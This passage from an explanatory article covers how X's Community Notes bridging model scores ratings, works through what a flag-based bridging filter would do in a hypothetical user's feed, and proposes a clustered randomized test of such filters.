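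The difference was closely associated with whether the feed had shown the author before. When a new author's copy competed with one from an author the feed had already shown, it ranked higher only 16 percent of the time. Even when the new author had more followers, their copy ranked lower in 74 percent of cases. Wang and Singhal didn't measure political slant, and most of the feeds' rules are secret, so some may accept posts only from an approved list of authors. Still, a feed that keeps showing the same authors is a poor source of missing voices. A designer could reserve part of the outside space for people the feed has never shown.

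### How Community Notes scores agreement

A bridging rule acts on a signal only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. People can still flag posts for partisan reasons, but one side's flags alone can't decide the result. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, whose volunteers rate one another's notes on misleading posts. X shows qualifying notes to everyone under the post. Community Notes doesn't hide posts or use the social graph, but a designer could apply the same scoring to flags.

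The software doesn't ask raters about their politics. It places them on a line according to how they have rated notes, so that people who tend to agree end up close together. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts it like this:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is. The rater's position on the line is *f*ᵤ, and the note's is *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks.

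For a simplified example, let *μ* be 0.2, let all raters be equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and put each rater at either 1 or −1 on the line. Ninety raters on one side call the first note helpful, and ten on the other side call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings exactly when *i*ₙ is 0.3 and *f*ₙ is 0.5:

- Raters at 1: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1
- Raters at −1: 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0

The note's average rating is 0.9, but its helpfulness is 0.3, so X doesn't show it. Another note averages 0.8 from each side. Its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.6, so it qualifies despite the lower average.

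The real model also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for position on the line, so it tends to attribute favorable ratings to shared politics where possible. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. The second note would then need 18 real ratings to qualify, since 0.6 × 18 / (18 + 9) = 0.40.

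This caution makes the system slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post already have. Among notes that failed only the helpfulness test, about a third would pass if they kept getting similar ratings. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm in 2025, publishes 6 percent of proposed notes. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since Meta replaced its US fact-checkers with this system (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).

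Agreement is hardest to reach on the most partisan subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement all disputed it. Both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

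X's single line can also miss some kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that split raters least on the second divide and 11.7 percent of those that split them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. A feed with a bridging rule for flags would also have to choose which divide to bridge. If Fay's contacts vote differently but all distrust health agencies, flags from both political sides could still hide every post from a health agency.

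Companies also keep some influence over what a bridging system produces. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer, built by X's Community Notes team, now produces 52 percent of the notes that X shows. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose among the notes submitted.

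### Fay's feed with a bridging rule

Fay's app could keep its threshold of three flags but require at least one from each political side. The chance that it hides a post would then be the chance of three or more flags, minus the chance of three or more flags that all come from one side.

An opposing post gets an average of 2.4 flags from Fay's 40 allies and 0.1 from her ten opposing contacts. The calculation uses the same Poisson formula as before:

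- Three or more flags from anyone: 1 − *e*^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 3.125) = 45.6%
- Three or more from allies and none from opponents: [1 − *e*^(−2.4) × (1 + 2.4 + 2.88)] × *e*^(−0.1) = 0.430 × 0.905 = 38.9%
- Three or more from opponents and none from allies: almost 0%
- Hidden: 45.6% − 38.9% = 6.7%

A post from Fay's own side gets an average of 0.4 flags from allies and 0.6 from opponents. It has an 8.0 percent chance of getting three or more flags and a 2.0 percent chance of getting three or more that all come from one side, so the app hides 6.0 percent of these posts. The table also includes abusive posts, which 10 percent of people on each side flag, and the harsh opposing posts from the earlier example, which 10 percent of Fay's allies flag but only 1 percent of her opposing contacts do.

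| Type of post | Hidden with any three flags | Hidden with three flags, at least one from each side |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 46% | 6.7% |
| Own side | 8% | 6.0% |
| Abuse that both sides recognize | 88% | 59% |
| Harsh opposing posts | 78% | 9% |

The slant nearly disappears, and opposing posts again make up about 30 percent of Fay's feed. But the app now misses 41 percent of the abuse instead of 12 percent. That means it hides 59 percent, or 62 percent by an exact calculation. It also lets through most of the harsh posts, and experiments that moved hostile posts down people's feeds suggest that Fay might feel less hostile without them.

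Most of the missed abuse gets through because only ten of Fay's contacts are her political opponents. If each has a 10 percent chance of flagging an abusive post, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them does. Lowering the threshold to two flags, one from each side, would raise the share of abusive posts the app hides by less than three percentage points. Counting flags from ten more opponents, recruited from outside her network, would raise that share to 83 percent. But the app would then hide about 13 percent of ordinary posts from each side, roughly twice as many as before.

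This rule would never hide anything for someone with no opposing contacts. Community Notes has a similar problem in languages with few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8 percent of notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes, and that the gap disappeared when they compared notes with the same number of ratings.

The app also has to determine which side each contact is on. It could ask, but many people would refuse or lie. It could infer their politics from their past flags, as Community Notes does from ratings, but most people flag too rarely for that to work well, and some would object to the app guessing how they vote. An attacker with fake accounts on both sides could also fake agreement, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes on X.

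### The test to run

All these figures depend on invented flag rates, so a designer should test a filter on real users before adopting it. The designer would randomly assign users to a feed without hiding, a feed that hides posts after any three friends flag them, or a feed that requires flags from both sides. Because users' flags affect their friends' feeds, assigning whole clusters of connected users would be better than assigning individuals. The software would log the posts each filter hid and, in the feed without hiding, the posts each filter would have hidden.

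A politically balanced panel would then rate a random sample of hidden and visible posts without knowing which were which. The designer would use these ratings to calculate, for each filter, the share of civil cross-cutting posts it hid and, separately, the share of abusive posts it hid. A single total would not distinguish a filter that hid 100 threats from one that hid 100 polite arguments. The designer would also need the share of civil posts from each user's own side that the filter hid, to tell a biased filter from one that hides too much of everything.

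A large slant, such as 46 versus 8 percent, would show up in a few dozen posts of each kind, but distinguishing 6.7 from 6.0 percent would take about 19,000 of each, and more if a few users supplied most of them. The test should run for several months and record whom people follow at the beginning and end, because a filter could look harmless in its first week but slowly narrow a network. At the end, the designer could show each participant a sample of the posts their filter hid and ask which they would have wanted to see.
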